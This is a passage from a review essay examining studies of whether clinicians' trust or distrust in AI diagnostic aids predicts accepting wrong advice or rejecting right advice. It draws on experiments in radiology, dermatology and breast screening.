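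Much of the other ambivalence in the study was about the profession. Participants mostly expected the system to reduce errors and save time, but damage doctors' prestige and their reputation among colleagues. A physician can fear a loss of prestige because she expects the software to be accurate, so a high N does not necessarily mean distrust.

Maier and colleagues also asked participants how torn, indecisive and mixed they felt, and measured resistance to change by asking whether they wanted to keep their current way of working. Age, gender, prior knowledge of AI, and positive and negative attitudes together accounted for 33% of the variation in resistance, after adjustment for the number of predictors. Adding the ambivalence score raised this to 37%, and then adding the feeling of being torn raised it to 41%. Once that feeling was in the model, the ambivalence score contributed almost nothing.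 Maier and colleagues infer that conflicting evaluations lead to resistance only when a person feels the conflict. That is plausible, but they measured everything in one survey, so resistance could also make people feel torn.

These results cast doubt on the prediction that ambivalent clinicians will use an aid and verify its output. An ambivalent physician might instead keep the aid out of her decisions, as a distrustful one would. Maier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ambivalent people looked for more information and considered several perspectives, and others in which they became indecisive or clung to old habits. Perhaps ambivalent radiologists will check an aid's marks if they can do so easily and avoid the aid otherwise.

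Neither Maier and colleagues nor Darla and colleagues observed anyone using an aid. Alberdi and colleagues did observe decisions, but compared readers with and without prompts, not readers with different attitudes. Kopka and colleagues measured trust and distrust and recorded whether people followed the advice, but their participants were members of the public. None of these studies measured both attitudes in clinicians and then observed their reliance, so none tested the four predictions.

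### Whether the attitude has a good reason behind it

A clinician's scores also don't measure whether her trust or distrust is justified. Starke and colleagues, in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sort attitudes by whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system deserves trust, and whether the person's reason is good. This produces eight cases, illustrated here mostly with their own examples.

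| | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a trustworthy system | It has passed proper validation. | It is convenient to use. |
| Trust in an untrustworthy system | Its advice in one case agreed with the guidelines. | The company advertised it aggressively. |
| Distrust of a trustworthy system | It gave one dangerous recommendation. | The person is prejudiced against the company's chief executive. |
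| Distrust of an untrustworthy system | Its makers trained it only on other groups of patients. | The person has the same prejudice. |

Only two of the eight cases are well placed, trusting a trustworthy system for a good reason and distrusting an untrustworthy one for a good reason. A clinician who trusts a good aid because it is convenient may get the same results as one who has read the validation study, but Starke and colleagues object that the first clinician is likely to trust a bad aid that is equally convenient. Their example of an untrustworthy system is Watson for Oncology, which recommended overly aggressive treatments, so some of the enthusiasm in the ambivalence study may have been misplaced.

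The classification is crude because it treats a system as either trustworthy or not. The Seoul software, for example, deserved far more trust on easy X-rays than on hard ones. Starke and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they define trust as trust in a system for a particular task, and reading easy X-rays and reading hard ones could count as separate tasks. But a radiologist would then need to know which kind of X-ray she was reading before she could decide whether her trust was justified.

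The definition of trust used by Starke and colleagues also creates a difficulty for the torn profile. They define trusting a system as giving it discretion over a medical question, and they note that a user who checks every recommendation against the guidelines has not, strictly speaking, trusted it. On that definition, a radiologist who verifies every mark cannot have high trust, even if she reports it on a questionnaire. On Lee and See's definition she can, because she may expect the aid to help her and still check its work. Researchers who want to identify clinicians with the torn profile therefore need a measure of trust that doesn't count checking as evidence of low trust.

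## Whether high trust leads clinicians to accept wrong advice

Lee and See expect overtrust to lead people to use automation where they should not, and medical researchers often explain over-reliance in the same way. This explanation combines the claim that clinicians often accept wrong advice with the claim that those who trust an aid more accept more of its wrong advice. There is far more evidence of over-reliance than there is that trust causes it, because many researchers gave clinicians wrong advice without asking how much they trusted its source.

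### Over-reliance in studies that did not measure trust

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each physician received a suggested diagnosis with every X-ray, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two picked at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

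When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both X-rays. Gaube and colleagues call these physicians susceptible. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians diagnosed both correctly.

These figures show that physicians often fail to correct wrong advice, but they are weak evidence that some radiologists are especially prone to this failure. They imply that radiologists misdiagnosed about half of the X-rays that came with wrong advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of misdiagnosing each of their two such X-rays, a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. Gaube and colleagues also had no group that read the X-rays without advice, so some physicians might have made the same mistakes without it.

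Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, did include unaided decisions. They tested software that reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviour that matches the diagnostic criteria for autism, and suggests whether the child has it. Each of 21 clinicians reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. With the software, 62.5% of their decisions were correct when its suggestion was right (20 of 32) and 40.0% when it was wrong (4 of 10). Without it, 66.7% were correct (28 of 42).

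The results differed between clinicians who had finished their medical training and those who had not.

| Right decisions with the software | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training not finished | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Training finished | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues report that this interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.031). They conclude that trainees tend to accept AI output uncritically, while experienced clinicians may rely too much on their own judgment. That is plausible, but the finding about wrong suggestions depends on ten decisions about two children, and an exact test of those decisions alone gives a p-value of about 0.08.

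In one of the two cases, the researchers had also accidentally left in the notes a sentence saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six clinicians who used the software made the right decision, but three of the six who worked without it also got the case wrong, even though they had no bad advice to follow.

Many other researchers have studied how clinicians work with AI, but few have compared attitudes with behaviour. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 57 measured trust. Some of the 57 used several methods: 41 used ratings or questionnaires, 19 used interviews or similar methods, and 17 measured behaviour, such as overriding the AI. Only six studies checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness. Ten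 of the 57 reported harmful mismatches, which included dismissing good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

Strong and colleagues conclude that these studies cannot establish how much clinicians' stated trust differs from their reliance. Their count of 57 also includes studies that inferred trust from behaviour, which cannot show whether trust causes that behaviour.

### Dermatologists who trusted the aid more

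Küper and colleagues tested most directly whether more trusting clinicians accept more wrong advice. In their study, 223 dermatologists each judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw a simulated aid's answer and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the aid was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five randomly chosen images. The dermatologists also rated five statements about the aid, such as "I believe in the system", on a five-point scale.

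Dermatologists whose first answer was right abandoned it after wrong advice in 82 of 569 cases (14%). This rate was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional point of trust. More trusting dermatologists also accepted right advice more often when their first answer was wrong, by about 5 percentage points for each point of trust. There is no sign that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

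Dermatologists' trust scores were only weakly related to whether they accepted advice, right or wrong. Küper and colleagues write that trust explained 24% of the variation in how often dermatologists switched to right advice and 21% of the variation in how often they kept their own right answers when the advice was wrong. Their test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%. The larger figures appear to be the unsquared correlations, 0.24 and −0.21, written as percentages.

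Higher trust may even have slightly improved the dermatologists' results. On average, each dermatologist had about 6.2 cases in which only the advice was right and 2.6 in which only their own first answer was right. If the increases of 5 and 7 percentage points apply evenly across these cases, an extra point of trust would lead to about 0.3 more corrections and 0.2 more mistakes per 24 images.

The result is less certain because the dermatologists rated their trust in the aid after using it, so those who had followed it may have reported more trust for that reason. However, participants who were generally readier to trust technology also trusted the aid more and deferred to it more, and judging 24 images is unlikely to have changed that general tendency.

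The scoring may also exaggerate how often dermatologists accepted wrong advice. Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 on the 100-point slider as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 for a malignant lesion would therefore be counted as abandoning a right answer, although she still thought the lesion more likely malignant than benign.

### Advice that clinicians trusted more

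A clinician's trust can also vary from one piece of advice to the next. She may be no more trusting than her colleagues but still follow mainly the advice she finds most convincing.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, collected the data needed to study whether high trust leads clinicians to accept wrong advice. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel and did not independently check their credentials. Each participant read 21 invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that the researchers had drafted with GPT-4. Ten of the recommendations were right, and the other eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and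 how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right, and gained or lost points.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 right ones (84%). These figures count 50 missing decisions as rejections, all from a group with a 45-second limit. Excluding those decisions, the rates are 52% and 87%. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations less, with an average rating 0.77 points lower than for right ones after adjusting for other factors. Gaube and colleagues' radiologists similarly rated the quality of wrong advice one point lower than that of right advice, yet misdiagnosed about half of the X-rays that came with wrong advice.

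Averages like these do not show how one person's trust affects her decisions. A nurse might accept every recommendation she trusts above a certain level, including many wrong ones, or accept some she hardly trusts because she has no better idea. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants were more likely to accept the recommendations they trusted more. Such a test would partly have compared intention with action, because one of the three trust questions asks how likely participants are to act on the advice.

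The researchers tested whether participants who trusted AI more at the start gave higher ratings later. The estimated increase was only 0.07 points for each additional point of initial trust (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.26). A clinician's answer to a general question about trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will respond to a particular recommendation.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model as an "agentic" system, meaning it could use tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator and show the results. Three physicians from different institutions judged its output on 315 cases with images, mostly from examinations and textbooks. For each case, they compared the model's written reasoning with and without tools, and ranked the final answers of three models by how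 willing they would be to adopt them.

Yan and colleagues report over-reliance in 23.9% of cases and aversion in 4.6%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The physicians ranked the agentic model's answer first in 49 of the 205 cases where it was wrong, and failed to rank it first in five of the 110 cases where it was right. They therefore ranked 95% of its right answers first and 24% of its wrong ones, which suggests that they were good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

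These rankings measure intention, although Yan and colleagues call them "behavioral trust". The physicians did not treat anyone or change a diagnosis of their own. They also had to rank one of the three answers first even when all three were wrong, so in some of the 49 cases they may have chosen the least bad answer. Another AI model graded the answers, counting one as right if the correct option appeared anywhere in a list of up to five.

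The published counts still allow a rough check on whether trust went with accepting wrong answers. The physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 265 cases and ranked its answer first in 153 of them. In the other 50 cases, they ranked its answer first only once. Working back from these totals gives the following ranges for the wrong answers:

| | Number of wrong answers | Ranked first |
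|---|---|---|
| Physicians preferred the reasoning | 155 to 161 | 48 or 49 (about 30%) |
| Physicians did not prefer the reasoning | 44 to 50 | 0 or 1 (about 2% at most) |

The physicians rarely wanted to adopt a wrong answer unless they had preferred the reasoning behind it. But they preferred the reasoning behind more than three-quarters of the wrong answers and ranked most of those answers second or third. Trust in the reasoning therefore seems to have been close to necessary for intended over-reliance, but far from sufficient. The causal direction is uncertain, because an answer that looks right can also make its reasoning look better.

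### Experiments that changed the presentation

To show that trust causes over-reliance, researchers would have to change clinicians' trust and then see whether they accept more wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues came close to this by changing the label on the advice. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI system, but the label made no significant difference to how accurately they diagnosed. Their lower opinion of AI did not measurably protect them from wrong advice. The researchers suggest that the change in opinion may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect the radiologists' real attitudes.

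In 2022, another team ran a randomised experiment with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, using the eight X-rays from Gaube and colleagues' study. The physicians looked at each X-ray and then saw the advice of a simulated aid, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians also saw a box around the area that supported the aid's diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison. The aid also gave a confidence level, chosen at random between 65% and 94%.

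When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% and 26.1% correctly, and the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. The researchers also calculated a "simple trust" score, which rises when a physician quickly agrees with the advice. Boxes raised this score by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

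The way advice is presented can therefore make physicians agree with it faster, whether or not it is correct. But speed of agreement is a behaviour, and physicians who saw boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful. The boxes also did not clearly increase wrong diagnoses, though each physician received only two wrong pieces of advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

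The aid's stated confidence had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their diagnoses. It mattered only in combination with the type of explanation and the physician's specialty. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists if the stated confidence was below 80% and helped the other physicians if it was higher. The researchers also drew less precise boxes at lower confidence, so the number alone may not have caused the difference.

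Other studies of explanations have mixed results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies, all with at least a moderate risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. In one of those two, 41 practitioners considering chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

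### Other reasons for accepting wrong advice

Some mistakes are harder to see than others. In the 2022 experiment, 53% of physicians correctly diagnosed one patient's pneumonia despite wrong advice, but only 14% found another patient's broken rib when the aid suggested a nodule. A random group of physicians received wrong advice on each X-ray, so differences in their general trust are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even with correct advice, only 54% diagnosed the broken rib. A physician who cannot see a fracture has little basis for rejecting the aid's suggestion, even if her trust in it is low.

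Clinicians may also stick to whichever answer comes first, an effect known as anchoring. Gaube and colleagues suggest that advice shown at the start leads physicians to look for features that confirm it. A clinician who has to answer before seeing the advice may stick to her own opinion, as many of the dermatologists did. They gave way to wrong advice in only 14% of cases, while the nurses and physicians in the vignette experiment accepted half of it. Anchoring could explain some of this difference, but most of it disappears when all cases with wrong advice are counted, because the 14% excludes every case in which a dermatologist was already wrong.

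| | Own answer before the advice | Wrong answers when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Yes | 625 of 1,115 (56%) |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | No | About 50% |
| Gaube and colleagues, other physicians | No | About 62% |
| Experiment on explanations, 2022 | Viewed the X-ray but gave no answer | 322 of 429 (75%) |
| Choudhury and colleagues | No | 374 of 748 (50%) |
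| Leroy and colleagues | No | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The dermatologists were wrong on 49% of these images before they saw any advice and on 56% afterwards, so the wrong advice added 7 percentage points of error. The errors in the other rows cannot be separated this way because Leroy and colleagues published unaided results for only one of their two cases with wrong suggestions, and the remaining experiments had neither a first answer nor an unaided group. The percentages can include errors that clinicians would have made without advice, so they are not rates of over-reliance.

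The two chest X-ray experiments used the same images, and the physicians who looked at the X-ray before seeing the advice made more mistakes than those who saw both together. Looking first is evidently not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice, although the experiments differed in other ways. In the 2022 experiment, for instance, physicians who accepted the advice could use its wording as their own report. To test anchoring fairly, researchers would randomly assign clinicians to record an answer before or after seeing the same advice.

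Low self-confidence is another possible cause. Küper and colleagues took an initial slider position near either end as a sign of confidence, and dermatologists who started there were less likely to follow the advice. But confidence did not change the relationship between trust and reliance, so trust and confidence seem to matter separately. In the autism study, trainees were much less confident than trained clinicians without the software (0.70 against 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 2), and the trainees' confidence rose to 1.15 with it. This fits the idea that trainees relied on the software because they doubted themselves, though Leroy and colleagues did not test that explanation.

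In the vignette experiment, the difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was larger among more self-confident participants and among those with over ten years of experience. Choudhury and colleagues treat both results as exploratory. Their questionnaire also measured general confidence, with items such as "I feel positive and energized about life", and a nurse who scores high on it may still doubt her diagnosis. Experience doesn't guarantee that clinicians will resist wrong advice either. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions about mammograms impaired the performance of even the most experienced radiologists.

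An overworked clinician may accept advice because checking it takes time. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* raises the possibility that repeated, demanding decisions led participants to adopt a quick rule about whether to use the explanations, but does not test it. The vignette experiment offers a crude test of time pressure. Participants with a 45-second limit accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations, and those without a limit accepted 49.5%. But the two groups read different cases, and 74% of those with the limit had more than ten years of experience, against 38% of the others. These differences could have hidden a real effect of time pressure. Strong and colleagues mention studies in which time pressure contributed to over-reliance. A 45-second limit on a short invented case is also very different from the pressure of a night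 shift in an emergency department.

A sensible policy can also lead a clinician to accept some wrong advice. The dermatologists were right on about 64% of the images by themselves, whereas the aid was right on 79%. When only one of the two was right, it was the aid in 71% of cases. A dermatologist who always followed the aid would have accepted all five of its mistakes and still made more correct diagnoses than her colleagues. She would have relied on the aid too much for those five images, but her high trust would have been in line with its record.

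This explanation does not work for the vignette experiment, in which the AI was right on only 10 of 21 cases and participants learned the result after every decision. The AI's first four recommendations were right, which may have given participants too good an impression of it. But only 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth, which was wrong, and that is below the average for all wrong recommendations. The early successes therefore cannot be the main reason participants kept accepting wrong advice, unless the fifth case was unusually easy.

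Low distrust could also explain the link between trust and over-reliance. None of the experiments described here measured distrust separately, so a trusting dermatologist may have accepted wrong advice because she expected the aid to help her or because she did not expect it to mislead her. Suppose only distrust affects whether clinicians accept wrong advice, and trust and distrust correlate at −0.55, as Scharowski and colleagues estimated for people who watched the same video. A correlation of −0.38 between distrust and accepting wrong advice would then produce the correlation of 0.21 between trust and accepting wrong advice that Küper and colleagues found. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure both attitudes in the same clinicians before giving them wrong advice.

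## Whether distrust protects against errors or only lowers use of the aid

Peters and Visser recommend some distrust because they expect it to stop people from accepting wrong advice but still let them accept right advice. In this view, a distrustful radiologist checks each of the aid's marks more closely and so can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. But if distrust is only low trust, a more distrustful radiologist will accept fewer marks, both right and wrong.

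The two predictions are easy to confuse, because when a clinician only becomes stricter, her acceptance of wrong advice may also fall more than her acceptance of right advice. Suppose she accepts any advice that looks convincing enough, and right advice looks more convincing on average. She accepts 95% of right advice and 74% of wrong advice. After hearing about some failures, she requires advice to be more convincing, and the rates fall to 84% and 50%. The gap has grown from 21 to 34 points, but she is no better at telling right advice from wrong, since the index d′, which allows for strictness, is about 1.0 both times. If she had become selectively vigilant, she might still accept 94% of right advice and only 50% of wrong advice, and d′ would rise to about 1.55.

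### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried to produce this kind of vigilance with an instruction. This is the image-sorting experiment in which trust fell and distrust rose after the advice got worse. The article's abstract states the reverse, contradicting the results. The 131 participants were students at Paderborn University and members of an online panel, not clinicians. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types by colour, curvature and proportions, and others sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated images.

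All participants first judged 216 images alone. In a later session they judged images again with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had constructed this advice so that it got worse during the middle 72 images and then recovered. They told one group that the AI was very good but could make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. They gave the other group the same information in a different order, and added that people can often spot such errors, that intuition is a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

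| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched right advice | 8,942 of 10,504 (85.1%) | 10,346 of 12,050 (85.9%) |
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 1,182 of 2,672 (44.2%) | 1,413 of 3,070 (46.0%) |
| Switched to right advice after a different first answer | 2,583 of 3,474 (74.4%) | 3,044 of 4,111 (74.0%) |
| Switched to wrong advice after a different first answer | 616 of 1,797 (34.3%) | 709 of 2,038 (34.8%) |

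The instruction made almost no difference. d′, calculated from the first two rows, is 1.19 with the sceptical instruction and 1.17 with the neutral one. Participants' final answers were right on 79.2% and 79.4% of the images, respectively, compared with about two-thirds when they worked alone. The advice was right in 79.7% of cases, so they would have done slightly better by following it every time.

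Peters and Scharlau also calculated how much the advice changed each person's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. Right advice helped the sceptical group a little less than the neutral group, a statistically credible difference. Wrong advice may have hurt the sceptical group a little less, but that difference could easily be zero. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction reduced over-reliance slightly at most and increased under-reliance. The sceptical instruction had an advantage in only one of the four versions of the experiment (shapes or pictures, in the laboratory or online), the one with shapes in the laboratory.

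This is good evidence against using the instruction but weaker evidence against distrust as a protection from errors, because the instruction barely created any distrust. The sceptical group reported slightly less trust and slightly more distrust, but both differences could be due to chance. A single warning at the start may wear off over 216 images. Peters and Scharlau mention a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance on a language model.

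Participants also differed in how much they distrusted the AI, regardless of what they had been told, and these differences are more informative about distrust itself. The table shows the correlations between distrust and how much each kind of advice improved performance.

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Change in performance with right advice | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| Change in performance with wrong advice | −0.39 | 0.32 |

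More distrustful people lost less when the advice was wrong (0.32) but also gained less when it was right (−0.26). Low trust predicts the same pattern, and the values for distrust look like those for trust with opposite signs and smaller sizes. If distrust protected selectively against errors, it would reduce the losses from wrong advice without reducing the gains from right advice.

A test of whether distrust is a separate dimension would compare people with equal trust. Peters and Scharlau report a strong negative correlation between trust and distrust but do not give the figure. If it was −0.70, holding trust constant would shrink the two distrust correlations to about 0.07 for wrong advice and 0.01 for right advice. If it was −0.50, they would be about 0.16 and −0.09, the pattern expected if more distrustful people simply accepted less advice, whether right or wrong. With 131 participants,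 both of these correlations could be due to chance. Peters and Scharlau also suspect that some participants answered the distrust question by reversing their answer about trust.

For the last 72 images, the advice was as good as at the start, but participants still reported more distrust than they had then. If distrust had made them selectively vigilant, they should have been more accurate than at the start, and if it had made them generally reluctant to accept advice, they should have been less accurate. Their performance was the same. The changes in attitude were small, so the result rules out neither account, but it gives some support to researchers who would study reliance without measuring attitudes.

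Participants may have been unable to check the advice. Some people in a pilot study never learned the rules for the shapes, and a person who can't tell the types apart gains nothing from looking twice. Peters and Scharlau suggest that distrust may help only people who know the subject well. If so, it could help radiologists, but this remains a hypothesis.

### Whether people look harder at wrong classifications

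Researchers can test whether wrong output attracts more attention before asking whether vigilance improves decisions. Paaßen and colleagues describe healthy distrust broadly, but Peters, in *Assessing visual attention when distrusting AI decisions*, defined it as a temporary state of increased attention and vigilance towards a decision that may be inadequate. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, then tried to measure that state without asking participants how they felt.

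They used a task in which two shapes flicker a few hundredths of a second apart and the participant says which flickered first. A theory of visual attention turns the answers into two numbers. Capacity, *C*, is how many such events a person can process per second, and weight is the share of that capacity that each shape receives. When the shares are equal and one shape has a head start of *t* seconds, the chance of a correct answer is

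1 − ½e^(−*Ct*/2)

A person with more capacity gets more of the close calls right. If one shape has a larger share, people report too often that it flickered first.

In the first experiment, 32 students saw pairs of shapes without any classifications. When one shape was harder to categorise, the researchers expected it to draw more attention. In pairs of a blue and a red shape, it drew less, taking 45% of the capacity against 55% for the easier one. The harder shape in these pairs was always red, so colour may explain part of the difference.

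The second experiment, with 51 students, added labels that participants were asked to imagine came from an AI. For each pair, the label was right for both shapes, wrong for both, or right for only one. After judging the flicker, participants said whether the label was right for each shape. Only people who had categorised at least 80% of the shapes correctly in a practice round could take part, so they had some ability to recognise a wrong label.

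When only one of the two labels was wrong, the wrongly labelled shape received as much attention as the correctly labelled one (50% each, with an interval from 49% to 51%). Easier shapes again received more attention than harder ones, whatever the label.

Capacity fell from an average of 112 events per second when both labels were right to 106 when both were wrong, and the interval for the difference runs from −2 to 14. By the formula above, that fall would reduce correct answers from about 80.3% to 79.3% at the shortest head start in the experiment, a sixtieth of a second. Peters and colleagues call the evidence for the difference anecdotal. They had allowed for a change in either direction, since wrong labels might raise capacity by making people more alert or lower it by giving them a mismatch to resolve. A fall fits the second explanation better. People whose capacity changed more were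 no better at judging the labels (a correlation of 0.04).

Peters and colleagues therefore found no sign of the extra attention that selective vigilance requires. They did not test whether distrustful people pay more attention, because they left the ratings of trust and distrust they had collected out of this analysis. They also let participants postpone some judgements, which would have shown whether people pause when they suspect an error, but only 12 participants ever did so. Deciding which of two shapes flickered first is also very different from searching a mammogram for a few minutes, where vigilance might consist of comparing the image with an older one.

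### Software flags in Swedish breast screening

Rejecting good advice does harm even if it also avoids some errors, and a large Swedish trial gives an idea of how much harm it does in a clinic. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, analysed the mammograms of 54,991 women. Two radiologists and a software aid read each examination independently. If any of the three flagged it, a panel of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

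| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| Software | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

The panel recalled women about a third as often when only the software had flagged them as when only one radiologist had, although cancer was over six times as common among those it did recall. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports this higher yield only for women the panel chose to recall. The panel may have chosen only the most suspicious images, so it does not follow that 22% of the other 1,800 women flagged by the software had cancer.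 If the panel had recalled women flagged only by the software at the 14.2% rate for those flagged by only one radiologist, it would have called back about 181 more. That would have found about 40 more cancers at a 22% yield, but only about six at 3.4%.

The whole table allows a fairer comparison because it shows the effect of each additional flag. When one radiologist had already flagged an examination, a flag from the second radiologist raised the recall rate by 43 percentage points, and a flag from the software raised it by 24. Yet the software's flag was much more informative: the panel found cancer in 0.5% of examinations that one radiologist alone had flagged, in 1.4% when the second radiologist agreed, and in 9.7% when the software agreed. These figures omit some cancers among women who were not recalled, but those are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Two radiologists' flags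 would have been as informative as one radiologist's and the software's only if about 52 of the 269 women whom the panel did not recall had cancer, a far higher rate than among those it did recall.

The panel therefore gave the software some weight, but less than its record deserved. Lunit's *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025), a press release from the company that makes the software, calls this a "trust gap". But Dembrower and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, acknowledge that the mammograms flagged by the software may "contain image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist". When only the software flagged an examination, two radiologists had already read it as normal, so the panel had a reason to doubt the flag whatever its opinion of software. Follow-up of cancers that appear between screenings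 should show how many the panel missed.

Radiologists do not always discount software. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI support, they flagged 318 of the 379 cancers and 126 healthy women. With it, they flagged 295 cancers and 57 healthy women, so they missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. Both changes moved them towards the software, which alone flagged 261 cancers and 15 healthy women. The radiologists may have flagged so many women without support because the set contained so much cancer, which would have made it easier for the software to reduce the number they flagged.

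### How much weight the aid receives

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam judge chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their judgements, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading and did not allow for the overlap between the two.

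Both errors are departures from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a disease by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the aid's output is nine times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if not. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If she gives the aid half its proper weight, she multiplies by the square root of nine, which is three, and gets odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. She may then decide against pneumonia.

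That calculation assumes the aid adds new information. If it is responding to the same faint shadow she has already taken into account, its output should raise her estimate less, perhaps only from 20% to 50%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap gives the aid's output too much weight, which is the opposite of the first error.

Underweighting of this kind is not vigilance, because a radiologist who halves the weight of every prediction treats right and wrong ones alike.

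### Why a clinician might discount good advice

The Swedish panel and the 180 radiologists could have behaved as they did without expecting harm from the software, so their behavior does not by itself show distrust. When a clinician disagrees with the aid, too much confidence in their own reading has the same effect as too little confidence in the aid, because the outcome depends on the relative weight they give each.

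Another possibility is that panel members did not know the software's flag was more informative than a second colleague's, and so had no reason to give it more weight. But telling clinicians an aid's general accuracy may not be enough. Küper and colleagues told their dermatologists how accurate the aid was, but the dermatologists still rarely switched to its correct advice, perhaps because they did not know that they were less accurate themselves.

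Fear of liability could make a radiologist recall either fewer or more of the women whom the software flags. She may worry about having to justify an unnecessary biopsy that only the software suggested. She may worry more about a lawsuit in which the record shows that she dismissed a cancer the software had marked. The second fear would lead to more recalls, so it cannot explain the Swedish pattern.

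One experiment could separate these explanations. Radiologists would first read mammograms alone. For each one, they would estimate the probability of cancer and decide whether to recall the patient. Researchers would then randomly vary what the radiologists knew about the aid's flags, themselves and their responsibility. Some weeks after the first reading, the radiologists would read the same mammograms with flags, some right and some wrong.

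| Explanation | What the researchers would vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the software | Whether the same flag appears to come from software or from a colleague | Radiologists follow the colleague's flags more, and the difference is largest among those with high distrust scores beforehand |
| Ignorance of its accuracy | Whether they see the aid's record on similar mammograms | Those who had underestimated the aid start to follow it more |
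| Overconfidence | Whether they see their own record from the first reading | Those whose first probabilities were too extreme discount flags most, and do so less once they see their record |
| Fear of liability | Whether the hospital takes responsibility for the decision | Decisions about recall change, but the stated probabilities of cancer do not |
| Signs that are hard to see | Nothing further | Radiologists dismiss the same flags whoever seems to have made them and whatever they know |

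Asking for a probability as well as a decision isolates the effect of liability, since a lawsuit can change what a radiologist does about a suspicious spot without changing how suspicious she finds it. The first reading isolates overconfidence, because an overconfident radiologist will give probabilities that are too extreme even without an aid to distrust. More than one explanation could be right.

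The researchers could also use the wrong flags to test selective vigilance, by comparing radiologists who had reported equal trust but different levels of distrust before the second reading. If the more distrustful ones had a higher d′, distrust would have an effect that low trust does not. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI but were no less affected by it. Distrust may therefore have only a small effect on decisions, and each radiologist would need to see far more than two wrong flags for the experiment to detect it.

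## Whether training produces calibrated reliance

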